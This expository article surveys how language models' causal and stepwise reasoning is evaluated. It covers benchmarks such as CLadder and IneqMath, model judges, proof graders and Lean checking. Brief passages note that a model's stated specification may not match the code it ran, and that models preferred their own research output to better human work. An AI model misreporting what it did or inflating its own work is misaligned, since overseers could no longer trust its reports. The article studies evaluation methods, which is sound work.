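One question asks how voting in a November 2007 municipal election affected people's chance of voting in a January 2008 primary. A simple comparison of voters with non-voters would mislead, since people who follow politics tend to vote in both. But the study had also sent mail encouraging turnout to randomly chosen households. The mail can serve as an instrument, meaning something that changes whether people vote in November and affects January only through that vote. The effect is then

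Cov(Y, Z) / Cov(D, Z),

where Z is the mail, D is voting in November, Y is voting in January and Cov is covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. If each household either gets the mail or doesn't, this equals the mail's effect on January turnout divided by its effect on November turnout. Suppose the mail raised November turnout by 5 percentage points and January turnout by 1. The estimated effect would be 1/5, or 20 percentage points. It applies only to people whom the mail persuaded to vote, which is why economists call it a local average treatment effect (LATE).

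The benchmark has 174 questions on 139 datasets. Of these, 120 questions come from political science papers and 54 from three textbooks. A model receives the question, the data and a description of the variables, and returns an estimate with its standard error and a specification of the design. The scorer compares these parts of the specification with the reference:

- the type of design;
- the causal quantity, such as LATE or the average effect over everyone;
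- the treatment and outcome variables;
- the control variables, which must include a minimum set and must leave out any that would bias the result, such as variables that the treatment itself changes;
- fields specific to the design, such as the instrument or a cutoff.

A specification is fully correct only if every part passes. One of the main checks on the estimate is whether it falls inside the reference's 95% confidence interval, that is, within 1.96 standard errors of the reference estimate.

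GPT-5.3 got the type of design right in 81.0% of cases, the outcome in 96.0%, the treatment in 87.4%, the causal quantity in 74.7%, the controls in 70.7% and the fields specific to the design in 90.8%. It got all six parts right in only 37.9% of cases (66 of 174). Much of this drop is expected, because if errors in the six parts were independent, all six would be right about 33% of the time. However, 83.3% of the estimates fell inside the reference interval.

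| Design | What it compares | Questions | Right type | Fully correct | Median error of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | Change over time in a treated and an untreated group | 67 | 94.0% | 59.7% | 9.7% |
| Regression discontinuity | Cases just above and just below a cutoff for treatment | 44 | 95.5% | 11.4% | 21.0% |
| Conditional exogeneity | Treated and untreated cases with the same recorded background | 40 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 4.0% |
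| Instrumental variable | Cases that an outside push did and did not reach | 22 | 86.4% | 36.4% | 50.1% |
| Randomised trial | Groups formed at random | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |

Accuracy in identifying the design does not track accuracy in estimating the effect. On problems whose reference design was conditional exogeneity, GPT-5.3 usually named the wrong design, yet its estimates were closer to the reference than on any other design except the single randomised trial.

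### How many good numbers came with a wrong design

The published totals imply that at least 79 of the 174 questions had an estimate inside the interval but a specification that the scorer marked wrong. Estimates fell inside the interval for 83.3% of the questions, or 145, while only 66 specifications were fully correct. Even if all 66 came with a good estimate, that leaves 145 − 66 = 79 good estimates with failed specifications. A test that scored only the estimate would have passed all 79, which are 45% of all the questions and 73% of the 108 with failed specifications.

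But a specification that differs from the reference isn't necessarily bad. In 28 of the 44 regression discontinuity questions, GPT-5.3 chose the right design but gave the causal quantity a different name. One concerns the incumbency advantage in elections to Japan's lower house, which the study measures among candidates who barely won or barely lost. The reference calls this a conditional average treatment effect, because it holds at a particular vote margin, while GPT-5.3 called it a LATE. Sawarni and colleagues count this as confusion with the effect that an instrument identifies. Economists often call an effect at a cutoff "local" too, though, so some of these failures may be about terminology. In another 7 cases, the reference used a conditional version of LATE and GPT-5.3 wrote plain LATE.

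Another 24 failures all come from one textbook dataset, on whether specialist home visits improve young children's cognitive scores. GPT-5.3 treated the data as a randomised trial and used no controls, while the reference treats them as observational and uses 25 controls. This is a real error, because the description given to the model never said that the visits were assigned at random, but the 24 failures are more like one error counted 24 times.

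These objections lower the guaranteed minimum from 79 of 174 to 20 of 150. Accepting all 35 disputed labels, and assuming that each was the only fault in its specification, would raise the number of correct specifications from 66 to 101. Dropping the 24 home-visit questions, and assuming that all their estimates were good, would lower the number of good estimates from 145 to 121. The real figure is probably higher than 20, because 45% of the failed specifications had more than one kind of error, so a new label would not have corrected all 35. Only results for each question would settle the figure.

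Each question also has only one accepted design. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that several may be defensible, and they suggest that GPT-5.3 often got a reasonable estimate from a plausible design other than the reference. The check on the numerical estimate is lenient because poor estimates can pass when the reference interval is wide, and the scorer can multiply an estimate by a factor such as 0.01 or 10 to correct a unit error.

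Other failures are harder to excuse. In 42 cases GPT-5.3 left out controls that the design required, and in 10 it included ones that would bias the result. For two questions about the effect of parliamentary gender quotas on health spending, it listed no controls, although the reference requires five earlier characteristics of each country, including trade and how democratic it was. Another study is about whether growing up with more sisters changes men's views on gender roles. Families with many girls may differ from others in many ways, so it uses the sex of the next-younger sibling, which is close to random, as an instrument. GPT-5.3 named the right treatment and outcome but no instrument. Anyone who relied on its specification would think that a few controls were enough to make the families comparable.

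### Formulas with more than one right answer

Researchers can avoid disputes about real studies by generating questions with a program, so that the correct graph, formula and answer follow from how each question was built. CLadder, which Jin and colleagues released in 2023, became a widely used test of this type. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes each example as having a causal graph of yes-or-no variables, a query about the graph, an engine that computes the answer, and a template that turns everything into an English question. The model sees only the English question and is meant to recover the graph, write the query as a formula, put in the probabilities and answer yes or no. This gives researchers several stages to score.

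The formulas distinguish observing something from making it happen. In the cold store, P(spoiled | display high) is the chance that a batch has spoiled when the thermostat's display shows a high temperature. P(spoiled | do(display high)) is the chance that it has spoiled after someone sets the display to a high number by hand. The first chance is large, but the second is no higher than usual because changing the display doesn't warm the store. CLadder has questions about both kinds of quantity and about counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened if something had been different.

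Even here, a single reference answer can be too strict. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes P(F | do(A), do(B), do(C), D) when the reference is P(F | do(B)). In the example's graph, A and C have no effect on F once B is set, and D adds no information. The two formulas therefore describe the same quantity, but a text comparison marks the model's answer wrong.

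Their program, DoVerifier, looks for a proof that two formulas are equal. It uses the rules of probability and do-calculus, which has three rules for rewriting formulas that contain interventions. One of these rules replaces do(Z) with an observation of Z. It applies if the outcome is independent of Z, given the other terms, in the graph without the arrows out of Z and the arrows into the other variables being set. Starting from one formula, DoVerifier tries every valid rewrite, then every valid rewrite of the results, for up to 20 steps in the CLadder test. If it reaches the other formula, the steps it took form a proof.

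| Model | Exact match | DoVerifier | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-it | 80% | 84% | 58% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 57% | 73% | 60% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 88% | 90% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 94% | 80% |

Mistral-7B moves from third place to first when equivalent formulas count as correct. Exact match had mostly measured whether a model wrote its formulas in the expected form. GPT-4o was a poor substitute. It scored Llama3.1-8B-Instruct 22 points lower than exact match did, so it must have rejected many formulas identical to the reference.

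DoVerifier's proofs hold for a given graph, which the model may have supplied. He and colleagues warn that a formula can be correct for the graph but useless if the graph is wrong. Most of the equivalences they found involved replacing an intervention with an observation, because CLadder's references are in observational form. When the graph makes the two equal, a model gets credit for either, whether or not it can identify the cases where they differ.

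### Patterns in generated questions

Generated tests can also include questions that don't require causal reasoning, as Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* by examining CLadder's code and output. Many of CLadder's questions about average treatment effects give the chance of an outcome with and without the treatment, then ask whether the treatment would increase the outcome. Comparing the two numbers nearly always gives the right answer, whatever the graph. For questions about collider bias, the generator sets the answer from the wording alone, so the answer to "Does X affect Y?" is always no and the answer to "Does X not affect Y?" is always yes. The generator computes a correlation and prints it in the question but doesn't use it to set the answer.

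To test how well such patterns predict the answers, they trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees. Its inputs included the question's length, a few of the probabilities in the question, and whether the question contained phrases like "less likely". The classifier answered 87% of questions correctly without producing a graph or a formula.

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
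|---|---|---|
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 94.5% |
| Effect of treatment on the treated | 99.0% | 88.6% |
| Average treatment effect | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| Natural indirect effect | 81.5% | 93.3% |
| Natural direct effect | 81.2% | 89.6% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 94.0% |
| All ten types | 86.8% | 94.7% |

Language models may have learned the same patterns, because copies of CLadder have been public since 2023. Four open models that had probably not seen it scored between 52% and 64%. After training on 2,000 labelled examples, they all passed 80%, and after 16,000 they all passed 94%. Clarke and colleagues also removed the background and the graph description, which a formal derivation needs. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points across five leading models. When the researchers removed some or all of the probabilities, which made the answer impossible to calculate,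 the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

Small changes to a question could greatly affect accuracy. Removing "hard" from "hard-working" in one question lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% over 100 runs to about 0%. On a nearly identical question about other variables, the model was right in only 8% of runs before any rewording.

Clarke and colleagues conclude that learned patterns are the most likely explanation for high scores on CLadder. This is convincing for question types such as collider bias, but less so for deterministic counterfactuals, where the random forest did no better than guessing and GPT-5.5 scored 94%. GPT-5.5 may have found subtler patterns there or worked out the answers. No one outside the developers can check the training data.

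Their last test was CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions with similar wording, where all the commercial models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, close to chance. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem that success on CLadder doesn't transfer, because the researchers asked for one-word answers, which may have held the models back. The random forest trained on surface features scored 79.1%, so CounterBench's answers evidently follow surface patterns too, and it is not a clean test of reasoning either.

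All of this concerns the final yes-or-no answer. Also scoring the graph and the formula would catch a model that only compares two numbers, but it would not remove the problem. The same program generates the graphs and formulas, so a model trained on enough of its output could learn which formula goes with which wording. Clarke and colleagues recommend keeping a generator private or, if that isn't possible, always reporting the score of a simple model trained on the same public data.

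### Four stages of a counterfactual

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, take the stages further apart. Their example is a student from a low-income family who had no tutoring, studied 5 hours a week and scored 78 on an exam. What would the score have been with tutoring? The four stages are:

1. Name the variables: the exposure X (tutoring), the covariate Z (family income), the mediator M (hours of study, one route by which tutoring affects the score) and the outcome Y (the score).
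2. Draw the causal graph that connects them.
3. State the change, which is that X goes from "no tutoring" to "tutoring".
4. Work out the new mediator and the new outcome.

In symbols, the last stage computes

Y′ = f_Y(x′, f_M(x′, z), z),

where x′ is the new exposure, z is the unchanged income, f_M gives the hours of study and f_Y gives the score. In the example, tutoring raises study time to 9 hours, and tutoring and study together raise the score to 85. A model that forgot to update the hours would get the wrong score even if it knew exactly how tutoring and study affect results.

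The researchers added reference answers for these stages to 11 existing datasets of text, images, mathematics and code, then tested seven models. At each stage they gave the model the correct outputs of the earlier stages, so that they could measure its ability at each stage separately. Otherwise, naming the wrong mediator would also lower the model's scores for the graph and the outcome.

Drawing the graph was easy, with F1 mostly above 0.9. Naming the variables was harder, and scores depended heavily on the material. GPT-5 scored between 87 and 92 out of 100 on everyday what-if questions and between 66 and 72 on programming tasks. Predicting the final outcome was harder still for several models. GPT-5 scored 88.0 on the everyday questions and 69.4 on the programming tasks, while Llama 4 Scout scored 63.5 and 39.2, even when given the correct variables and graph.

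The high score for graphs probably overstates what the models can do. The graph has much the same shape each time, with arrows from exposure to mediator to outcome, so a model that already has the variables can fill in a template. Yang and colleagues also attribute the result to the task being rule-based. And because each stage is given correct inputs, its score doesn't show how well a model would do relying on its own earlier answers. If each of four stages succeeded 90% of the time, independently, only about 66% of complete runs would be free of errors.

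The stage scores helped show which stages to improve to raise the final outcome score. Giving four models extra tools for naming the variables raised that score by 1.2 to 4.2 points, while prompting them to work through the mediator and outcome more carefully raised it by 3.3 to 11.2 points.

Using a single reference answer is a problem here too. One item reads "A person is running a marathon and collapses", and the reference mediator is dehydration. With one style of prompt, models answered "overexertion" or "lack of training". Yang and colleagues treat this as overthinking because the text doesn't directly support those answers, but it doesn't mention dehydration either, and many readers would accept overexertion. Items like this may explain some of the low mediator scores.

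### Answers that have to fit together

If nobody can agree on a reference, researchers can still check whether a model's answers agree with one another. Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, use the fact that some causal quantities combine by simple rules. One is the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), the chance that Y would happen with X and would not happen without it. Suppose X affects Y only through C, nothing unrecorded affects both a cause and its effect, and X never prevents Y. Then

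PNS(X to Y) = PNS(X to C) × PNS(C to Y).

If the true values of the two links are 0.8 and 0.5, the whole effect is their product, 0.4. A model that gives 0.8 and 0.5 for the links but 0.6 for the whole effect has both links right, but its answers are inconsistent. If it gives 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 instead, its answers are consistent, but the first link and the whole effect are wrong. Scoring both accuracy and consistency distinguishes these cases, and the consistency check doesn't need reference values.

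Their test uses a story about a party where the host hands out sweets to the guests. Xinyu needs at least 7 to be happy. Ara is happy if he gets at least 7 or if Xinyu is happy, and similar rules link the other guests. The model answers yes-or-no questions about whether a guest is happy, first as the story stands and then with one guest's happiness fixed. The researchers compute the PNS from many such answers and repeat this to get 1,000 estimates of each quantity. They call a model valid on a quantity if at least 90% of its estimates are within 10% of the true value, and consistent if at least 90% of the combined estimates are within 10% of its own direct estimate.

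Of seven models, only OpenAI's o1 was both valid and consistent. When GPT-4o was prompted with two worked examples, on average more than 77% of its estimates for individual links were close to the truth, as were more than 95% of the products of those estimates. But when the researchers estimated the whole effect directly, from questions about the first and last guests, none of its 1,000 estimates was close. GPT-4o could handle neighbouring guests, whose connections the story states, but not the longer connection that follows from them, a failure that scoring the links alone would have missed.

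This was one small problem, which Maasch and colleagues use to demonstrate the method rather than to rank models. The rule for combining links also holds only for graphs of certain shapes. A model with the same bias in every answer can still pass the consistency check. In the cold store, a system that always confuses the compressor with the thermostat could give consistent answers about both.

### Reported stages and used stages

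In some tests, models judge a causal chain instead of producing one. In *CausalityCheck*, Li, Duo and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 99.8% of a set of causal questions correctly but correctly judged only 59.5% of causal chains as valid or invalid. GPT-5 scored 99.5% on the questions and 49.3% on the chains, where guessing would give about the same score. Li and colleagues say the question scores are inflated because the questions use sentences from news articles that the models may have seen in training. Another weakness is that language models wrote both the valid and the invalid chains, though people checked them. Judging a supplied chain is also a different task from answering the question, so a low score doesn't show how a model reached its correct answers.

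When a model writes the stages itself, reference answers can still show only whether each step is correct, not whether later steps depend on it. In the image networks, the flexible counting module received the finding module's output but could count without using it, so a correct set of boxes would not have proved that the count came from them. When the counting module only adds up the probabilities it receives, the count has to depend on them because the module has no other input.

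Language models have no such restriction. In the test by Sawarni and colleagues, GPT-5.3 returned its specification together with the code that produced its estimate. The scorer compared the specification and the estimate with the reference, but those checks don't establish that the code followed the specification. GPT-5.3 could list all the right controls but leave them out of the calculation, or name the wrong design but run the right one. Any of the 66 fully correct specifications could have such a mismatch. Someone could read the code to find out. A chain of thought has no code to read, so a test of step dependence has to change the steps.

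## Checking individual steps with human graders, model judges and proof checkers

Reference answers work when a stage has one correct output or a few equivalent ones. Most written reasoning allows more variation, because two people can solve the same problem correctly in a different order and through different intermediate results. Grading free-form reasoning therefore requires judging whether each step is acceptable in context. The grader can be a person, another language model, or a program that checks formal proofs.

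### What makes a step acceptable

A step is valid if its calculation or inference is correct. It is relevant if it deals with something the problem requires, and coherent if it follows from the steps before it. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) scores relevance and coherence separately from correctness, because a true statement can be useless or unconnected to the earlier steps.

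Suppose a cold store receives 6 trays of 12 vials. Staff throw away 9 spoiled vials and pack the rest in boxes of 7. How many boxes do they fill? A model writes four steps:

| Step | Valid | Relevant | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 12 = 74 vials arrived | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two trays hold 24 vials | Yes | No | Yes |
| 74 − 9 = 63 vials are left | No | Yes | Arguable |
| 63 ÷ 7 = 9 boxes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

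The number of vials that arrived is 2 too high, and the subtraction then comes out 2 too low. The errors cancel, so the final answer of 9 boxes is correct. The solution gets full marks for end-task accuracy, but a grader who reads the steps finds two invalid ones. It's arguable whether the subtraction is coherent, since it starts from 74, the number the model had just calculated, but 63 is the wrong result. Without a written rule for such cases, two careful graders may give different scores.

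Researchers also have to combine the step marks into one score. This solution gets 50% if the score is the share of valid steps, and 0 if a single invalid step fails the whole solution. Many studies use the stricter rule, which penalises long solutions because they have more steps that can go wrong.

### Human graders

In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways…*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) scored answers and reasoning separately. They gave five models 300 arithmetic word problems and 300 deduction problems in several formats, including true-or-false and multiple choice. Three trained students read the outputs and accepted the reasoning only if every step was correct.

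| Model and question | Correct choice | Correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, arithmetic, answer is "false" | 97.3% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4o, deduction, answer is "false" | 97.0% | 68.3% |
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic, answer is "false" | 96.7% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 7B, deduction, answer is "true" | 99.3% | 30.7% |
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic, answer is "something else" | 16.7% | 80.0% |

An answer score can overstate or understate a model's reasoning. A model can easily be right for the wrong reason when the answer is "false". If the question proposes 48 and the correct result is 36, a model that calculates 35 will still reject 48. Gemma chose "true" for nearly everything, so it scored 99.3% when that was correct and 19.0% when it wasn't. In the last row, GPT-3.5 usually worked out the right number and found that none of the listed options matched it, but then failed to pick "something else".

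Each student graded different outputs, so the study doesn't measure how often two graders would agree. For open questions with a short answer, Song and colleagues took reasoning accuracy to equal answer accuracy, so they would miss reasoning errors that cancel out and leave the answer correct. The models also date from 2024.

Models of about that age showed much larger gaps on harder problems. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) cites a manual analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues of 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. When OpenAI's o1 gave the right final answer, its whole solution was correct only 12.5% of the time. The figure was 14.3% for o3-mini and zero for DeepSeek R1.

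### The gap in stronger models

In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between finding an answer and justifying it in 29 models. Their test, IneqMath, has 200 new problems written by olympiad medalists. A simple problem of this kind asks for the largest C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive a and b. Trying a = b = 1 shows that C can't exceed 2, and 2 is the right answer. But one example doesn't prove that the inequality holds for every other pair, so a model that stops there hasn't justified its answer.

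Four model judges looked for one fault each:

- a general conclusion drawn from a few examples, which on average affected 59.7% of a model's solutions;
- a missing or unjustified step (85.0%);
- a rounded number where the argument needs an exact one, such as 1.414 for √2 (26.9%);
- an arithmetic error (6.8%).

A solution counted as fully correct only if the answer was right and none of the judges objected.

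| Model | Right answer | Right answer, no fault found | Share of right answers with no fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.5% | 3.0% | 8% |
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 8% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 13% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 24% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 57% |

Grok 3 mini has the highest score in the table for answers alone, and o3 has the lowest. But o3 has the highest score for complete solutions by a wide margin, even though the limit of 10,000 tokens per response reduced its score. With a higher limit, that score rose to about 31%.

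The most common fault was a missing justification rather than a false statement. Marking these gaps is fair because the prompt asked for rigorous steps, but the scores therefore reflect how complete the written arguments were more than how many errors they contained. The judges also made mistakes. On 80 solutions that people had labelled, three of the four judges agreed with the human label in 91% to 96% of cases, and the arithmetic judge agreed in 71%. A sound solution fails if any one judge wrongly objects. Even so, the four narrow judges did much better than a single general judge that assessed everything at once, which agreed poorly with people.

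By 2026 the gap had narrowed in the strongest models. Arkoudas and Batzoglou gave 24 models 300 short proofs, half of them correct, in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". A model had to say whether each proof was correct and, if it wasn't, identify the first error. A program scored the responses, so the results don't depend on anyone's opinion of a step.

| Model | Correct verdict | Correct verdict and correct first error |
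|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 23% |
| o3 | 92% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 94% |

GPT-4o's verdicts were no more accurate than chance, and its score fell by more than half when it also had to find the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell by 3 points. The gap could have been much larger even with verdict scores near 100%, because half of the proofs contain an error. A model that judged every proof correctly but always pointed to the wrong place would score 100% on verdicts and 50% when it also had to find the error.

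Arkoudas and Batzoglou cite an earlier study, published in 2024 by Nguyen and colleagues, that found the opposite trend, with a gap of around 16 points that grew with model size. They attribute their own result to the best models relying less on superficial patterns. The two studies also measured different things. Nguyen and colleagues examined the models' own reasoning on factual questions, while Arkoudas and Batzoglou had models check proofs that someone else had supplied.

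The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tested models on the 2026 Olympiad, whose problems appeared after the models had finished training. A proof earned 7 points if it was complete and none if any essential step was left unproved. Claude Fable 5 completed all six problems, while the weaker models never solved Problem 3 in 18 attempts. A different frontier model audited each proof, and three former medalists reviewed the audits. Model graders are now common because few people can read thousands of long proofs, but the accuracy of the scores depends on how well those models judge proofs.

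### Showing the judge only what came before

A judge who knows how a solution ends may read its early steps too kindly. In the vial problem, a judge who sees that 9 boxes is right may let "74 − 9 = 63" pass, because 63 is the number that leads there. Do and colleagues designed causal stepwise evaluation (CaSE) to prevent this. "Causal" here refers to the order of the text and has nothing to do with causal reasoning. For step k, the judge sees the question Q and the steps before k, and returns

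score of step k = judge(step k | Q, step 1, …, step k − 1).

It never sees the later steps or the final answer.

To test the method, Do and colleagues took 100 solutions to school problems and 100 to competition problems, half of them with at least one error. Six mathematics teachers, three per set, marked whether each step was relevant and whether it was coherent. The correctness labels came from earlier datasets. The researchers then compared CaSE with judges that saw the whole solution and gave eight judgments of it.

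Most steps in these solutions are good, so a judge that approves every step scores high on accuracy. Macro-F1 is a fairer measure because it averages the F1 score for good steps and the F1 score for bad steps. The table gives macro-F1 on the competition problems, first for judges that saw the whole solution and then for CaSE.

| Judge model | Relevance | Coherence | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
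| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.48 → 0.63 | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.38 → 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.70 → 0.68 | 0.80 → 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.80 → 0.82 |

On this measure, CaSE helped the smallest judge a great deal but barely helped the larger ones. GPT-4o's plain accuracy at judging correctness did rise, from 82% to 92%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hindsight, because a judge that takes one step at a time has less to process at once, which may be enough to help a small model. Even the best judges stayed near 0.7 on relevance and coherence, perhaps partly because people also find these qualities hard to define.

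The teachers' labels also showed that, among solutions to the school problems that contained an invalid step, those with only relevant and coherent steps still reached the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 24% for the others. Do and colleagues take this as evidence that relevance and coherence contribute to success, though it rests on only about 50 solutions. It is also a reason to be cautious about end-task accuracy, because flawed solutions were more likely to be scored as correct when all their steps were relevant and coherent.

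Do and colleagues also used CaSE to choose training data. Developers who train models on worked solutions usually have more solutions than they need, some of poor quality. The researchers had a judge score the steps of candidate solutions for relevance and coherence, removed the solutions that scored poorly and trained models on the rest. These models answered more questions correctly than models trained on data chosen by simpler rules, including those of an earlier method called s1. A judge with imperfect scores can be useful here because the selection only has to improve the average quality of thousands of examples, whereas deciding whether one particular solution is sound requires more accurate scores.

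Telling a model to keep each step relevant and coherent, with no extra training, raised accuracy on a competition test by 1.1 points on average, a small gain on a test with few questions.

### Planted errors and false alarms

Human labels are expensive and sometimes wrong, so another way to test a judge is to plant an error in a known place. *C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) started from PRM800K, a collection of 800,000 human labels for steps in mathematical solutions. Mittal and Arike kept 450 solutions in which people had approved every step, with a median length of 13 steps. A language model then rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed from what came before, for example by flipping a comparison or misapplying a rule. This measures step correctness, though Mittal and Arike call it a test of "causal faithfulness". They did not test whether the answers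 depended on the steps.

The judges did two tasks. In one, they received the altered step and the steps before it, and assessed whether it followed from them. In the other, they received the whole solution and had to locate the error, if there was one. Mittal and Arike repeated both tasks on the unaltered solutions to count false alarms.

| Judge | Single step: errors caught | Single step: false alarms | Whole solution: errors noticed | Whole solution: false alarms |
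|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% |

The model judges were much better at detecting an error than at locating it. When shown the whole solution, o4-mini reported an error in 94.2% of the altered solutions but named the right step in only 68.0%. DeepSeek-V3.1 had caught the most errors when shown a single step, so a developer choosing a judge by that rate would have picked it, but it named the right step in only 55.8% of the altered solutions, the lowest of the three.

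False alarms explain part of this reversal. DeepSeek-V3.1 also rejected 29.6% of the correct steps. If we subtract each judge's false alarm rate from its detection rate, o4-mini is the best judge in both tasks, with 81.6 points on single steps and 53.8 on whole solutions. DeepSeek-V3.1 comes last on single steps, with 65.1.

These false-alarm rates matter a great deal when errors are rare. If 100 of 1,000 solutions contained an error, o4-mini would, at these rates, flag 94 of those and 364 of the 900 sound ones. Only about one in five flagged solutions would contain an error. Some of the false alarms may be real errors that the human labellers missed, but probably not most of them.

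False alarms remain a problem when steps are judged one at a time. If a judge has a false-alarm rate of 10.4% per step and its false alarms are independent, it will object at least once in 76% of sound 13-step solutions. A method like CaSE therefore needs a rule for combining step scores, and failing a solution at the first objection would be a poor rule.

Judges find missing steps even harder to notice. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and asked judges to rate how complete the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. With 70% deleted, the average score was still around 3. The judges apparently mistook smooth text for complete reasoning. The reference scores for this task came from GPT-4.1, which had seen the deleted steps, so this evidence is weaker than that from planted errors, where the right answer is certain.

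A marking scheme can make a judge even more lenient. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a proof that a human grader gave 2 points out of 7. A model judge without the scheme gave it an average of 1.94 over 16 attempts, but the average rose to 7.00 when the judge had the scheme. Each line of the scheme described part of a correct proof, such as defining a graph or applying a certain theorem, and the flawed proof contained something resembling each part. According to the paper, this happens mainly in smaller models, while larger ones use the scheme as background and still check the argument.

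### Models that judge their own work

Many systems have a model review its own output before anyone else sees it. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether a model applies the same standard when reviewing as when writing. They asked each of ten models for a correct answer with an explanation that was correct, incomplete or deliberately wrong. In a separate request, the same model judged what it had written.

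They corrected the results for chance with

(agreement rate − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate),

so that 0 means guessing and 1 means that the model always recognised its output as what it had been asked to write. For correct answers with wrong explanations, the average was 0.58. If chance is one half, that corresponds to agreement in 79% of cases. GPT-4o scored 1.00 and GPT-5 scored −0.05, so a newer model isn't necessarily better at this. For correct answers with incomplete explanations, the average was −0.08, no better than guessing, which fits the trouble that judges had with deleted steps in C²-Faith.

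A low score may mean either that the model overlooked a bad explanation or that it failed to write a bad one. The test can't distinguish between the two because no one else checked the explanations.

A high self-agreement score isn't reassuring either. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the scores with a set of clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy on medical exam questions. For example, a model that leaves out the same safety warning when it writes advice and when it reviews that advice still agrees with itself. The study covered only ten models, and the pattern didn't hold across topics within a model, so some other difference among the models may explain it. The results are still enough to show that self-agreement can't replace checking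 whether the steps are correct.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested whether model judges favour their own proofs by including proofs written by some of the judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 91% of its own proofs and 89% of o3's correctly, while o3 judged 81% of its own and 92% of Gemini's correctly. The rate at which o3 accepted wrong proofs was 33 percentage points higher for its own than for Gemini's, but the samples were too small to rule out chance. The researchers conclude that there is no compelling evidence of bias.

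The results differ for open-ended work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports that models working on research tasks preferred their own output to better human work. The two findings are compatible because a short list of rules determines whether a proof in propositional logic is right, leaving little room for taste, while the quality of a research report depends on what the judge thinks is important. Using a judge from a different model family avoids the most direct form of self-preference, but the judge would still miss mistakes that many models share.

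### What a proof checker verifies

In mathematics, a program can check the steps instead of a judge. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. According to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), it is the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians, and recent AI models have made it practical for them to verify their own papers with it.

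Lean counts a proof as complete only after a small program called the kernel accepts it. If someone tried to prove "6 × 12 = 74" while working out the number of boxes, the kernel would reject it, so a second error could not cancel it out. This is the strictest test available for whether a step is valid, but it doesn't check whether the step is relevant. The kernel would accept the statement that two trays hold 24 vials, which is true but doesn't help find the number of boxes.

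Strict proof checking has a drawback as a measure of reasoning because it can't distinguish a bad plan from a good one written down carelessly. Arkoudas and Batzoglou asked models to write proofs in a simple formal language, then scored them with both a strict checker and a lenient one that allowed small slips. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60% under the strict rules and 94% under the lenient ones, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 93% and 99%. In one slip that the lenient checker allowed, GPT-5.2 needed "B implies A" from "B if and only if A" but used the rule that gives "A implies B".

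The kernel also checks only the statement that someone wrote in Lean. A person has to read that statement to check that it matches the original question. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that a translation error produces no warning, only a true but irrelevant theorem. In the vial problem, someone could formalise the question with boxes of 9 instead of 7, and Lean would then accept a valid proof that staff fill 7 boxes.

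A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't verify its main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, and about 45% of them came with some Lean code, according to the blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon, the post adds that of 290 theorems with code, around 38 (about 13%) had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results.

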